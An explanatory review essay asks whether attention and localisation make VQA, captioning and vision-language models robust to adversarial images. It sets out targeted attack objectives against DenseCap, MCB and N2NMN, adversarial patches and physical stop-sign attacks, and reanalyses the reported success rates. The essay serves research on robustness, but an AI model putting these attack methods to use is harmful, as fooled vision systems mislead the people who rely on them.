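# Does visual attention make multimodal models robust to image perturbations?

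## How models select image regions, and why that was expected to protect them

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task and released a dataset of about 0.25 million images and 0.76 million questions. They observed that such questions target particular areas of an image, sometimes a detail in the background. Someone who wants to know the colour of a traffic light, for example, looks at the light, not the trees beside it. Many VQA models have a comparable step that gives each part of the image a weight, or keeps some parts and drops the rest. This step is generally called localisation, whether its output is a map of weights, a bounding box or a crop.

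Designers added localisation to make models more accurate, but it also raised hopes of robustness. Small changes to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, can make an image classifier fail. A model that draws its answer from the one relevant region should be less vulnerable, because less of the image affects its answer. Newer systems still have this problem. *PDA* (2026), which proposes a defence for vision-language models (models that take images and text together and produce text), shows undefended models misidentifying the type of a soup or the colour of someone's clothing in altered images.

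### Grids, boxes and tokens

The oldest of the designs still in discussion is soft attention over a grid. Yang, He and colleagues (2015), in *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering*, passed a 448 × 448 pixel image through a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the picture, and obtained a 14 × 14 grid of feature vectors. Each of the 196 vectors describes one patch of 32 × 32 pixels. A separate network turned the question into a vector $q$. What follows is the same in most models of this family, and *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (2017) gives it in its most compact form:

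$$a_i = s(v_i, q), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad \hat v = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

A small learned network $s$ compares the features $v_i$ of region $i$ with the question and produces a score $a_i$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one. The model then adds up the region features in proportion to their weights and uses the resulting vector $\hat v$ in place of the image from then on. Because every weight is positive, every region contributes something to $\hat v$. Overlaying the weights on the image gives the attention map. Yang and colleagues ran this step twice. When the question was what is sitting in the basket on a bicycle, the first pass spread its weight over the bicycle, the basket and its contents, and the second concentrated it on the dogs.

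A grid divides the image without regard to its contents, so an object may be split across four cells. Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, replaced the cells with region proposals, which are boxes that an object detector, Faster R-CNN, draws around things it recognises. Their model keeps the boxes with high enough detection confidence, averages the features inside each box into one vector, and uses the formula above to give these vectors soft weights that depend on the question. They likened the choice of boxes to "hard" attention, which discards whatever it does not select. The detector chooses the boxes before the model uses the question. The model won the 2017 VQA Challenge with 70.3% accuracy.

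Current vision-language models do the selecting inside a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, the image tokens, a small connector maps them into the language model's own space, and *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes how the model then joins them to the text tokens and processes the whole as one sequence. In every layer each token gathers information from the tokens before it. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, write the weight that token $i$ places on token $j$ as

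$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_k}}\right)$$

where $x_i W_Q$ is the "query" of the receiving token, $x_j W_K$ the "key" of the token it draws on, and $D_k$ their length. If $i$ is a word and $j$ runs over the image tokens, these weights form an attention map for that word. Other architectures, Flamingo among them, keep the image tokens out of the text sequence and read them through separate cross-attention layers, but the operation that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) sets out for these is once more a weighted sum with text on the query side and image on the key side.

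A transformer has many layers, and each layer has several attention "heads" with their own weights, so the attention map shown in a paper is either one of many maps or an average. Token order also matters. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out that image tokens can draw only on what comes before them. When the question follows the image, it cannot affect the image tokens, so it can guide the selection of image regions only through the attention weights of the text tokens.

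### Kinds of perturbation

An adversarial example is an image changed within a set limit so that the model gives a wrong answer. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, state the condition for a targeted attack, in which only one answer chosen in advance counts as success. For an image $x$, a question $Q$, a target answer $y^t$ and a limit $B$, the attacker looks for an image $x^\ast$ with

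$$f(x^\ast, Q) = y^t \quad \text{and} \quad d(x^\ast, x) \le B$$

Here $f$ gives the model's answer and $d$ measures the distance between the two images, for instance the root-mean-square difference of their pixel values. To find such an image, the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(J(x^\ast, Q),\, y^t\big) + \lambda\, d(x^\ast, x)$$

The vector $J$ holds the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the target answer is probable. The second term penalises distance, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. Unlike training, the procedure keeps the model's parameters fixed and changes the pixel values step by step in the direction given by the gradient. An attacker who wants any wrong answer drops the target and instead increases the loss on the correct answer.

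Optimised noise changes many pixels slightly, while an adversarial patch replaces a small area with any content. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) let every pixel in their patch take any value and did not require the patch to be inconspicuous. Ordinary corruption, such as blur, fog, sensor noise or compression, is not optimised to fool the model. Edits to the content of an image, such as painting out a parked car, can change the correct answer. A robust model asked about the colour of a traffic light should change its answer if someone repaints the light a different colour, but not if someone repaints the car.

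A white-box attack uses the model's weights, which are needed to compute a gradient. An attacker without the weights can compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers, but transferred perturbations are usually much weaker. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) tested image classifiers with noise that was at most slightly visible. The classifiers kept 10% to 20% accuracy when the noise was computed on the classifier under attack, and 40% to 60% against the most damaging noise computed on a different network. A defence that holds against transferred noise may therefore still fail against a white-box attack.

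### The argument for protection

If attention worked perfectly, the evidence region, the part of the image a person would need to answer, would carry nearly all the weight, and every other region would have a weight close to zero. Any change in those other regions would be multiplied by that near-zero weight, so no change there could matter. *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation* (2018) builds a defence on the expectation that regions outside the attended area should contribute only trivially to a correct prediction. An attacker could then affect the answer only by changing the few pixels in the evidence region, with the same limit on the change to each pixel.

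Some statements in the VQA literature seem to imply that attention protects models from image perturbations. Yang and colleagues wrote that their network gradually filters out noise, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) says attention filters out "a lot of irrelevant noise". But in both cases, noise meant ordinary clutter, such as the street and windows behind a bicycle, rather than anything designed to mislead the model.

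The argument holds for damage that isn't aimed at the model, at least for image classifiers. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared DeiT-small, a transformer that applies attention to 196 image patches, with ResNet50, a convolutional network of similar size that they trained the same way. They applied ordinary corruptions at the highest severity to 96 of the patches. Of the images that both models had originally classified correctly, ResNet50 then got 18.2% wrong and DeiT-small 7.4%. The transformer's attention maps showed low weights on the corrupted patches, even when these were on the main object.

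The best early evidence that localisation protects against deliberate attacks comes from Luo and colleagues, who tested its crudest form, cropping. For each image, they computed the smallest perturbation they could find that pushed the right label out of a classifier's top five guesses. This reduced the accuracy of the network AlexNet from 78.4% to 0.5%. Cropping the perturbed image to a hand-drawn box around the object and enlarging the crop brought accuracy back to 78.0%. When they placed the crops using a saliency model, which predicts where people would look, accuracy was 70.8%.

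These results support a narrower claim than the argument needs. When Luo and colleagues confined the noise to the object's box, it did nearly as much damage as noise over the full image, whereas noise confined to the background left accuracy about 40 points higher. Most of the harmful noise therefore already lay inside the region that a good localiser keeps, so the crop did not help by excluding it. They suggest that cropping helps because the network tolerates an object that has moved or grown, while the noise, once shifted and rescaled, no longer lines up with what it was computed for. An attacker who knows the crop can compute noise for it, and when they tested this on three networks, accuracy fell to between 1.8% and 3.1%. Choosing a different crop restored most of the lost accuracy. They also note that the saliency maps stayed stable because the noise had been made to fool the classifier,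 not the saliency model.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, made a similar argument about boxes. Another group had made posters and stickers that caused a classifier to misread stop signs in tightly cropped photographs. Lu and colleagues ran two standard object detectors on the same material, and both found the doctored signs about as well as real ones. They reasoned that a detector has to search for its own box and never places it quite exactly, so a hostile pattern would have to work at many offsets and scales at once. They did not claim that detectors are immune, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) showed that they are not. Its posters and stickers, designed to fool detectors, made a real stop sign go undetected from different distances and angles.

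### The feature path and the weight path

The argument for protection treats the attention weights as given. They are not: the model computes them from the same perturbed image. Let the perturbation change the features by $\Delta v_i$ and the weights by $\Delta \alpha_i$. For small changes, where the product of the two is negligible, the attended vector moves by

$$\Delta \hat v \;\approx\; \underbrace{\sum_i \alpha_i\, \Delta v_i}_{\text{feature path}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i \Delta\alpha_i\, v_i}_{\text{weight path}}$$

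The argument is sound for the feature path, where the weights stay fixed and the content of the regions changes, because a region with a small weight can have little effect. It does not cover the weight path, where the content stays fixed and the weights change, because it rests on the assumption that this term is zero.

An example with invented numbers shows that either path is enough. Suppose a model is asked whether a traffic light is red or green, and the image has three regions containing the light, a tree and a shop's green awning. Each region's features are reduced to one number, positive for red and negative for green. The model answers "red" if the weighted sum of these numbers is above zero.

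| Invented example (weight × feature) | Light | Tree | Awning | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.70 × 1.0 | 0.20 × (−1.0) | 0.10 × (−2.0) | +0.30 | red |
| Feature path only | 0.70 × 0.5 | 0.20 × (−1.0) | 0.10 × (−2.0) | −0.05 | green |
| Weight path only | 0.56 × 1.0 | 0.16 × (−1.0) | 0.28 × (−2.0) | −0.16 | green |

In the second row, the perturbation halves the light's feature and leaves the attention map unchanged. The awning has a weight of only 0.10, so an attacker would have to change its feature seven times as much to get the same effect. This is the protection that the argument promised. The clean weights come from scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, and the perturbation in the third row removes the protection by raising only the awning's score, from 0 to 1.25. The light still has twice the weight of the awning, so anyone who glanced at the map would say that the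 model was attending to the right place. A real perturbation changes both features and scores, so smaller changes to each are enough. The answer stays red if only the light's feature falls to 0.75 or only the awning's score rises to 0.69, but it turns green if both happen.

It is less clear how much attacks use the weight path in practice. Lovisotto and colleagues made the same split for image-classification transformers by applying the product rule to the gradient of an attention head. The term that runs through the weights was typically about twenty times smaller than the term that runs through the features. An attack that follows the gradient will therefore tend to treat the attention weights as constants. The weight path could still matter for larger changes, because a gradient describes only small steps. In the example above, the slope of the sum with respect to the awning's score is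 −0.23, so a linear estimate gives a sum just above zero after the score rises by 1.25. The true value is −0.16, because the softmax is exponential in the score.

Lovisotto and colleagues avoided the weak gradient by targeting the query-key products before the softmax. In trained transformers, the queries tend to lie close together and the keys form a separate cluster, so moving one key towards the queries can give it most of their attention weight at once. With this objective, patches covering 0.5% of the image reduced the accuracy of some vision transformers to as low as 0%. Gu and colleagues found that an ordinary attack on the classification loss, run for 10,000 steps, also drew attention to the patch without a special objective. Optimising one of an image's 196 patches fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet50 on 30.6%, and optimising two raised these rates to 95.4% and 59.3%.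 DeiT-small had coped better than ResNet50 with ordinary corruption. The patch's position also made little difference to the transformers, while the convolutional networks were most vulnerable near the centre of the image. If changes outside the object could not affect the transformers, a patch in the corner should have been much less effective.

Attention does not always make models less robust. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) added a sequence of attention "glances" to a classifier and trained it on adversarial examples. Its robustness on ImageNet improved, and improved further with more glances. Yet some of the images that still fooled it contained large, recognisable structures from the target class, which drew attention away from the main object. The training may have made the image features harder to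 exploit than the attention weights, but the result does not settle this.

### What to check when an image changes

*Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) shows attention maps from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. In these maps, an attack shifts the attention onto another object or the background, or makes it vanish. A changed map alongside a wrong answer is weak evidence that the change caused the error, because the same noise may have produced both.

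Researchers can tell whether a perturbation moved the attention map just by comparing the attention weights before and after it, although in a transformer they must first choose which layers and heads to read.

Attention weights alone cannot show whether an attack has changed which image regions an answer depends on. Kang and colleagues found that large multimodal models put high weights on certain image tokens unrelated to the text, and that removing those tokens did no significant harm to the responses. In *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) separate plausible explanations, which match what a person would regard as relevant, from faithful ones, which reflect what the answer depended on. They test for dependence by removing regions and running the model again. In the invented example, removing the awning and rescaling the other weights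 leaves the answer for the clean image at red. After the attack on the light's feature, the same removal changes the answer from green back to red, so the answer now depends on the awning even though the attention map is exactly as it was.

An attack succeeds if it changes the model's answer or, in a targeted attack, changes it to the one the attacker wanted. The answer can stay the same despite a large shift in the attention map if the newly weighted regions also support it, and it can change even when attention stays on the relevant regions.

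## Dense captioning: correct boxes with false captions

Lu and colleagues reported that stop signs made to fool a classifier did not fool two object detectors. This finding prompted Xu and colleagues to carry out what was probably the first study of adversarial examples against models that combine images and language. They asked whether other forms of localisation, or the language side of a model, might also be an effective defence. They attacked two VQA models that have attention maps and one dense captioning model, which draws boxes on an image and describes the contents of each. The captioning model is the simpler test case because its boxes and descriptions are separate outputs that can be checked separately.

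The detector result that prompted the study lasted only two months. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), who had co-written the stop-sign report, fooled the detector Faster R-CNN. Small perturbations to a single digital image were enough to make it miss a stop sign. A pattern that had to work across many video frames, as the camera approached the sign, needed large and obvious changes. When they printed three such patterns and stuck them to a real sign, two fooled the detector only occasionally. The main obstacle was therefore the changing view, not the detector's search for a box.

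Xu and colleagues avoided that obstacle by using a white-box attack on fixed digital images, so the noise reached the model exactly as they had computed it. They limited their conclusion to non-physical settings, and their result is compatible with the original stop-sign report, which was about printed signs filmed from a distance.

### How DenseCap finds and describes regions

The attacked model was DenseCap, which Johnson, Karpathy and Fei-Fei (2015) designed to describe many parts of an image in short phrases such as "mane of a zebra" or "red light". A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of features, with one grid point for every 16 pixels in each direction. At each point, the model starts with 12 boxes of different shapes and predicts, for each one, a confidence score and four corrections to its position and size. An image of 720 × 540 pixels yields more than 17,000 candidate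 boxes. The model ranks them by confidence, drops boxes that largely overlap a higher-ranked one, and keeps a fixed number. Johnson and colleagues kept 300, while Xu and colleagues used 1,000.

The model captions each remaining box separately. It samples the features inside the box onto a small, fixed-size grid, and another network condenses them into a vector of 4,096 numbers. A recurrent network then writes the caption one word at a time. It receives this vector at the start and no other information from the image.

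Two aspects of DenseCap's design help an attacker. First, Johnson and colleagues sampled the features by interpolation so that they could train the whole model at once, and interpolation also lets the gradient of the caption error flow back through the box to the pixels. Second, the convolutional network processes the whole image before the model cuts out any region, so the features inside a box carry some information from around it. Johnson and colleagues credited this context for DenseCap's advantage over a captioner that received each region as a separate crop. The same context lets noise outside a box affect the caption.

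### One false caption for every region

DenseCap's training loss has five terms. Four cover the boxes, because the model predicts positions and confidences twice, once when it proposes regions and again just before captioning. The fifth, the caption term, is small when the model assigns a high probability to each word of the correct caption. Johnson and colleagues gave the caption term a weight of 1.0 and each box term a weight of 0.1.

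Xu and colleagues used this loss against the model. They took the true regions $R_i$ of an image and paired every one with the same false caption $C^t$. They then treated these pairs as the new ground truth and changed the pixels to reduce the loss, with the usual penalty on distance. With the training weights, the objective is

$$\min_{x^\ast}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}}\big(x^\ast, \{(R_i, C^t)\}\big) \;+\; 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{boxes}}\big(x^\ast, \{R_i\}\big) \;+\; \lambda\, d(x^\ast, x)$$

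where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{boxes}}$ is the sum of the four box terms. Minimising the caption term pushes the description of every region towards the false sentence. The box terms stay small only if the model still finds the true regions.

Xu and colleagues built three sets of images and captions from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people drew boxes on photographs and described what was in each box. Caption A tests a few captions on many images, and Caption B tests many captions on a few images. For the Gold set, they chose images that DenseCap had captioned correctly and picked unrelated target captions by hand.

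| Set | Target captions | Images | Failures | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption A | 5, chosen at random | 1,000 | 17 of 5,000 pairs | 99.65% |
| Caption B | 1,000, chosen at random | 5 | 148 of 5,000 pairs | 97.24% |
| Gold | chosen by hand | 100 | 1 image | not given as a percentage |

The figures for Caption B do not agree with each other. The count of 148 comes from the supplemental material to *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, and it gives a success rate of about 97.0%. A rate of 97.24% would mean 138 failures, so one of the two numbers may contain a wrong digit. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion. (For Caption A, 17 failures in 5,000 is 0.34%, not the 0.35% in the paper.)

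All 17 failures in Caption A had the same target, "white clouds in blue sky", so the other four captions succeeded on all 1,000 images. Caption B had 148 failures, almost nine times as many. Each of its captions was tried on only five images, so these failures must involve at least 30 different captions. Success seems to depend partly on which caption the attacker wants, and Caption A's five captions are too few to show this. Caption B is therefore the better test of whether an attacker can plant an arbitrary caption, while Caption A is the better test of whether the choice of image matters.

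### How lenient the success test was

These success rates depend on a generous definition. An attack counted as a success if at least one of the model's five top-ranked captions scored above 0.15 against the target on METEOR, an automatic measure of sentence similarity. Visual Genome has an average of 43.5 described regions per image, so the attack tried to make the model produce the target caption for dozens of regions, but only had to get something like it into one of the top five captions.

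Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, introduced the measure to evaluate machine translation. The version that Xu and colleagues cite is from Denkowski and Lavie (2014), in *Meteor Universal*. It first aligns the words of a candidate sentence with those of a reference sentence. Identical words get full credit, while shared stems, synonyms and listed paraphrases get partial credit. Precision $P$ is the share of the candidate's words that have a match, and recall $R$ is the same share for the reference. In both, a content word such as "window" has a weight of 0.75 and a function word such as "on" a weight of 0.25. With the parameters for English, the score is

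$$\text{METEOR} = \left(1 - 0.6\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^{0.2}\right)\cdot\frac{P R}{0.85\,P + 0.15\,R}$$

where $m$ is the number of matched words and $c$ the number of unbroken runs they form. The fraction on the right stays close to recall, and the bracket lowers the score when the matched words are scattered.

One of the five target captions was "a window on a building". The table below shows the results of applying the formula by hand to three captions that DenseCap produced for adversarial images with this target. Only identical words count as matches.

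| Caption from DenseCap | $P$ | $R$ | METEOR | Above 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red and white flag on a building" | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.26 | yes |
| "a large white building" | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.17 | yes |
| "window with white frame" | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | no |

The caption about a flag ends in the same three words as the target, so it passes, and it would have passed even at 0.25, the strictest METEOR threshold that Xu and colleagues used. The only one of the three captions that describes a window fails. These captions did not decide whether an attack succeeded, since the model also produced the exact target for the same images. But they show that captions with different meanings can score above 0.15. The caption for an unaltered photograph of a flag on a building might also pass, and Xu and colleagues do not report how often clean images would have met their criterion.

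In DenseCap's own evaluation, Johnson and colleagues found average METEOR scores of 0.26 to 0.31 for its captions, depending on where the boxes came from. A captioner trained on whole images instead of regions averaged 0.17 to 0.21, which is still above the threshold of 0.15. But this comparison makes the threshold look somewhat more lenient than it was, because Johnson and colleagues compared each caption with all the human captions for the image, and a sentence is more likely to resemble one of many references than a single target.

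Xu and colleagues also counted exact matches, which are much less likely to happen by accident. For each $K$ from 1 to 5, they measured the share of the top $K$ captions that were identical to the target, averaged over the 1,000 images in Caption A. The average was above 30% for all five targets. For three of them, the top-ranked caption matched the target exactly in more than half of the images. This measure understates the attack's success, since it counts "a window in a building" as a miss.

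The attack's true success rate probably lies between the two measures. The Gold set suggests it is closer to the upper one. Its targets were irrelevant to the images, which makes accidental matches much less likely, and the attack still failed on only one image in 100. Even the exact-match figures show that DenseCap's localisation did not protect its captions.

### Why the boxes stayed in place

In the examples that Xu and colleagues inspected, the model still localised objects in the adversarial images. In one photograph it drew boxes around the plates and labelled them all "a window on a building". From another photograph they made five adversarial images that looked identical, each with a different target caption. In four of them the top-ranked boxes all enclosed the same tree, but the captions for the tree depended on the target and included "head of a person", "the plate is white" and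 "the water is calm". They did not report how much the boxes overlapped with those on the clean images.

The boxes stayed in place because the box terms in the attack's objective penalised any perturbation that moved them away from the true regions, so their accuracy does not show that the region proposals withstood the attack. Xu and colleagues explained that other researchers had already fooled object detectors, and that their own aim was to fool the captioning part of the model while leaving the regions unchanged.

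An attacker can instead target the boxes. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* describes attacks that make a detector miss real stop signs, as well as inconspicuous stickers that make it recognise stop signs that do not exist. The 2022 survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* covers later adversarial stop signs that consistently fooled Faster R-CNN in real driving.

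An attack can also produce a correct box with a false label without aiming for one. In one of their single-image tests, Lu, Sibai and Fabry confined the noise to the stop sign and used an objective that only lowered the detector's score for "stop sign". Faster R-CNN still detected an object there but labeled it a vase. This single result suggests that DenseCap's accurate boxes and false captions are not just a product of the unusual objective.

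The DenseCap attack worked almost entirely through the feature path, since the model selected much the same regions as before. Localisation gave little protection in the very case where it was supposed to help, partly because the attacker could change every pixel, including those inside the boxes. Some recent attacks on vision-language models also leave the attention map intact.

The experiment gives less evidence about which pixels the false captions depended on. Xu and colleagues let the noise cover the whole image and did not test the noise inside and outside the boxes separately. A box shows only which region its caption was meant to describe, and DenseCap's features also carry some context from outside the box, so a caption attached to the tree may have depended partly on noise elsewhere in the photograph.

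Captioners that don't use region proposals have also proved vulnerable. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced Show-and-Fool, an attack on captioners that pair a convolutional network with a recurrent one and write a single caption for the whole image. They could make these models produce randomly chosen captions or keywords from images that looked much like the originals, and they report that the adversarial images could be made to transfer well to other captioning systems. Whether boxes make the attack harder is still open, because the two studies attacked different models on different tasks. A direct test would run the same attack, with the same limit on the noise, on two captioners that differ only in whether they select regions first.

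## Two question-answering models whose attention maps moved

DenseCap's boxes stayed in place partly because the attack's objective penalised any movement. When Xu and colleagues attacked two VQA models, their objective covered only the answer and the size of the perturbation. The attention maps could therefore move, and they did in the examples the researchers showed. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) first reported the VQA attacks alone, in *Can you fool AI with adversarial examples on a visual Turing test?*, and added the captioning model later.

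### A fixed network and an assembled one

*Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding* (Fukui, Park and colleagues, 2016) introduced MCB. An ensemble of seven MCB models won the 2016 VQA Challenge. MCB runs the same network for every question. It turns the image into a grid of feature vectors and combines each with a vector for the question. Earlier models mostly joined the two vectors end to end, added them, or multiplied them number by number. Fukui and colleagues wanted every number in one vector to interact with every number in the other, which requires an outer product. For two vectors of 2,048 numbers, that product has about 4.2 million entries, and scoring 3,000 possible answers from it would take 12.5 billion weights. MCB approximates the product with random projections, using only 16,000 numbers.

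Two small layers score each combined vector, and soft attention turns the scores into a weighted sum of the grid's features. MCB then combines this sum with the question again and picks one of the 3,000 most frequent answers in its training data. The question therefore affects both how much weight each region gets and how MCB uses the weighted features to choose an answer.

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, built N2NMN, which assembles a different network for each question out of nine kinds of small modules. For the question "What color is the traffic light?", a "find" module produces an attention map for the light, and a "describe" module works out the colour by computing

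$$y = W_1^{\top}\big(W_2\,\hat v \odot W_3\,q\big), \qquad \hat v = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention map's value at location $i$, and $q$ represents the question words relevant to this module. The matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ are learned, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element, and $y$ contains a score for each possible answer.

A recurrent network chooses the modules and their order from the question alone, so noise in the image cannot change this layout, but it can change the attention maps that one module passes to the next. The "exist" and "count" modules receive only an attention map, so noise must change that map to affect their answers.

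The two models are about equally accurate. With the same image features, N2NMN scored 64.9% on a standard VQA test set and MCB 64.7%.

### An objective in three parts

The aim is again an image $x^\ast$ near $x$ for which the model gives the target answer $y^t$. At every step the attack checks which answer the model currently gives, $y^p$, and changes the pixels so as to reduce

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{L}\big(J(x^\ast,Q),y^t\big)}_{\text{raise the target}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_1\,\mathbf{1}[y^p\neq y^t]\,\Big(\log K-\mathcal{L}\big(J(x^\ast,Q),y^p\big)\Big)}_{\text{lower the current answer}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_2\max\big(0,\;d(x^\ast,x)-B+\epsilon\big)}_{\text{stay within the limit}}$$

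The loss $\mathcal{L}$ of an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. Reducing the first term therefore makes the target more probable.

The second term makes the current answer less probable. The factor $\mathbf{1}[y^p\neq y^t]$ is 1 while the model gives some other answer and 0 once it gives the target, so the term disappears when the attack succeeds. $K$ is the number of possible answers. The most probable of $K$ answers has a probability of at least $1/K$, so adding $\log K$ keeps the term from becoming negative. This constant doesn't affect the direction of the search.

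The third term is zero until the distance comes within $\epsilon$ of the limit $B$. Xu and colleagues measured distance as the root-mean-square difference between pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255. They set $B$ to 20 and $\epsilon$ to 2, so the penalty begins at a distance of 18. They set $\lambda_1$ to 1 and $\lambda_2$ to 10.

The search starts from the original image with some random noise added. It runs for at least 50 steps, then stops as soon as the model gives the target answer, or at 1,000 steps if it never does. The researchers ran the search from several random starting points and kept the best result.

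They developed this method from an attack by Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. That attack has remained in use as a test of defences, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as more powerful than the fast gradient method, though more expensive to compute. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest perturbation that produces the target. In the version for ordinary Euclidean distance, they minimise

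$$\lVert x^\ast-x\rVert_2^2 \;+\; c\cdot\max\Big(0,\;\max_{i\neq t} Z_i - Z_t\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the model's raw score for answer $i$, before the softmax, and $c$ is a constant. The second part is the margin by which the best other answer leads the target.

Carlini and Wagner chose this margin after comparing seven objective functions. The usual cross-entropy loss, the first term of the VQA attack, performed worst because no single value of $c$ kept it in balance with the distance throughout the search. The VQA attack largely avoids this problem because it has no distance term to balance until the image nears the limit.

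Its second term also makes it similar to the Carlini-Wagner margin. The log of a softmax probability is the raw score minus a quantity that is the same for all answers, so with $\lambda_1 = 1$ the first two terms add up to $Z_p - Z_t + \log K$. Until the target answer has the highest score, this is the Carlini-Wagner margin plus a constant.

Once the target leads, the margin is zero, and the Carlini-Wagner attack only minimizes the perturbation, which tends to leave the target barely ahead. The VQA attack still has its first term, so it can keep raising the target's probability. Xu and colleagues wanted this because users might be suspicious of an answer with a low confidence score. They saw no benefit in a smaller perturbation if people could not notice the larger one.

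For comparison, they also ran a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack with a fixed constant of 0.1, chosen by grid search. Carlini and Wagner used a binary search to find the constant, so their original method might have done slightly better. The formula for this baseline in the supplemental material seems to contain a misprint. It subtracts the target's loss from the current answer's loss and replaces negative results with zero. The current answer always has the lowest loss, so the result would always be zero and the attack would have nothing to optimize. The attack succeeded on most targets, so the code presumably subtracted the losses in the opposite order.

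### Whether the distance limit holds

Xu and colleagues proved that the image with the lowest possible value of their objective lies within the limit $B$, provided that

$$\lambda_2\,\epsilon \;>\; \mathcal{L}\big(J(x,Q),y^t\big) + \lambda_1\log K$$

Any image beyond the limit has a distance penalty of more than $\lambda_2\epsilon$. The unaltered image has no distance penalty, and its first two terms add up to at most the right-hand side. If the condition holds, the unaltered image has a lower value than any image beyond the limit, so none of those images can be the best one.

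With the settings in the paper, the left-hand side is 10 × 2 = 20, and log 3,000 is about 8.0, so the guarantee holds if the target's loss on the clean image is below about 12.0, a probability above roughly 6 in a million. A model that gave 3,000 answers equal probability would have a loss of 8.0 on each, so a plausible target should meet the condition easily. The condition may fail for an answer that makes no sense for the question, because a trained model can give it an extremely small probability. Xu and colleagues do not report the initial losses.

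The proof also assumes that the search finds the exact minimum of the objective, which 1,000 steps may not reach. Before stopping, the algorithm checks the model's answer but not the image's distance from the original. The average distance was below 10, half the limit, which is better evidence than the proof that the images stayed within it. A few images could still have exceeded the limit, but the overall success rates probably don't depend on them.

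### How often the attacks succeeded

For the most careful test, the Gold set, the researchers picked 100 photographs and wrote a suitable question for each, keeping only questions that both models answered correctly. They then chose a target answer that fit the question but was wrong for the photograph. Their attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack each succeeded in all 100 cases against both models. Almost every target answer reached a probability above 0.7.

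A larger set, VQA-A, combines 6,000 question-answer pairs with five photographs, for a total of 30,000 triples. The popular half of the pairs uses the 1,000 most frequent questions in the data, each with its three most frequent answers. The rare half uses the 1,000 least frequent questions, each with its three least frequent answers. The researchers had first removed answers that appeared fewer than three times, many of which were typing errors.

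| Targets | Triples | Success on MCB | Success on N2NMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold: plausible but wrong | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| VQA-A: popular pairs | 15,000 | 98.1–98.2% | 98.4–98.5% |
| VQA-A: rare pairs | 15,000 | 91.2–92.1% | 90.0–93.8% |

The ranges give the lowest and highest success rates across the five photographs. With popular and rare pairs combined, the rates lie between 94.3% and 96.2%, and the Carlini-Wagner attack's rate was less than one percentage point lower for every photograph on both models. The new objective therefore made little difference to whether an attack succeeded, and its main advantage was that it gave the target answer a higher probability.

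These figures are less reliable than the Gold result, for two reasons. Xu and colleagues could not check whether each target was wrong for its photograph, so they may have overstated the attacks' success by including targets the model would have given anyway. One of the popular pairs in a later test is "Is it raining?" with the target "no", which is already the right answer for most photographs. They also required an exact match, which understates the attacks' success. When the target was "to left" and a model answered "left", they counted the attack as a failure.

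Success depended much more on the target than on the photograph. Of the rare pairs, 88.9% succeeded against MCB on all five photographs and 6.0% on none, so only about one in twenty had mixed results. To test this further, the researchers built VQA-B, which combines ten pairs with 5,000 photographs. Against each model, nine of the ten pairs succeeded every time and one essentially never did.

A different pair failed for each model. MCB never answered "playing wii" when asked why a girl was standing in the middle of a room with an object in each hand, and mostly answered "yes". N2NMN usually answered "china" instead of the target "japan" when asked who had manufactured a plane. The first version of the paper mentions one photograph on which this attack worked.

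N2NMN gave its target answers lower probabilities than MCB did, most clearly for the rare pairs. Xu and colleagues concluded that N2NMN's modular design makes it slightly more resilient. The success rates do not support this, since on the rare pairs N2NMN was harder to attack on two photographs and easier on three. The lower probabilities could also have other causes. The researchers do not report how confident the two models were on clean images, and their copy of MCB had been trained on additional data from Visual Genome. The stopping rule may also matter, because a target that takes the lead at step 10 has 40 more steps to gain probability, while the attack stops immediately if the target takes the lead at step 200.

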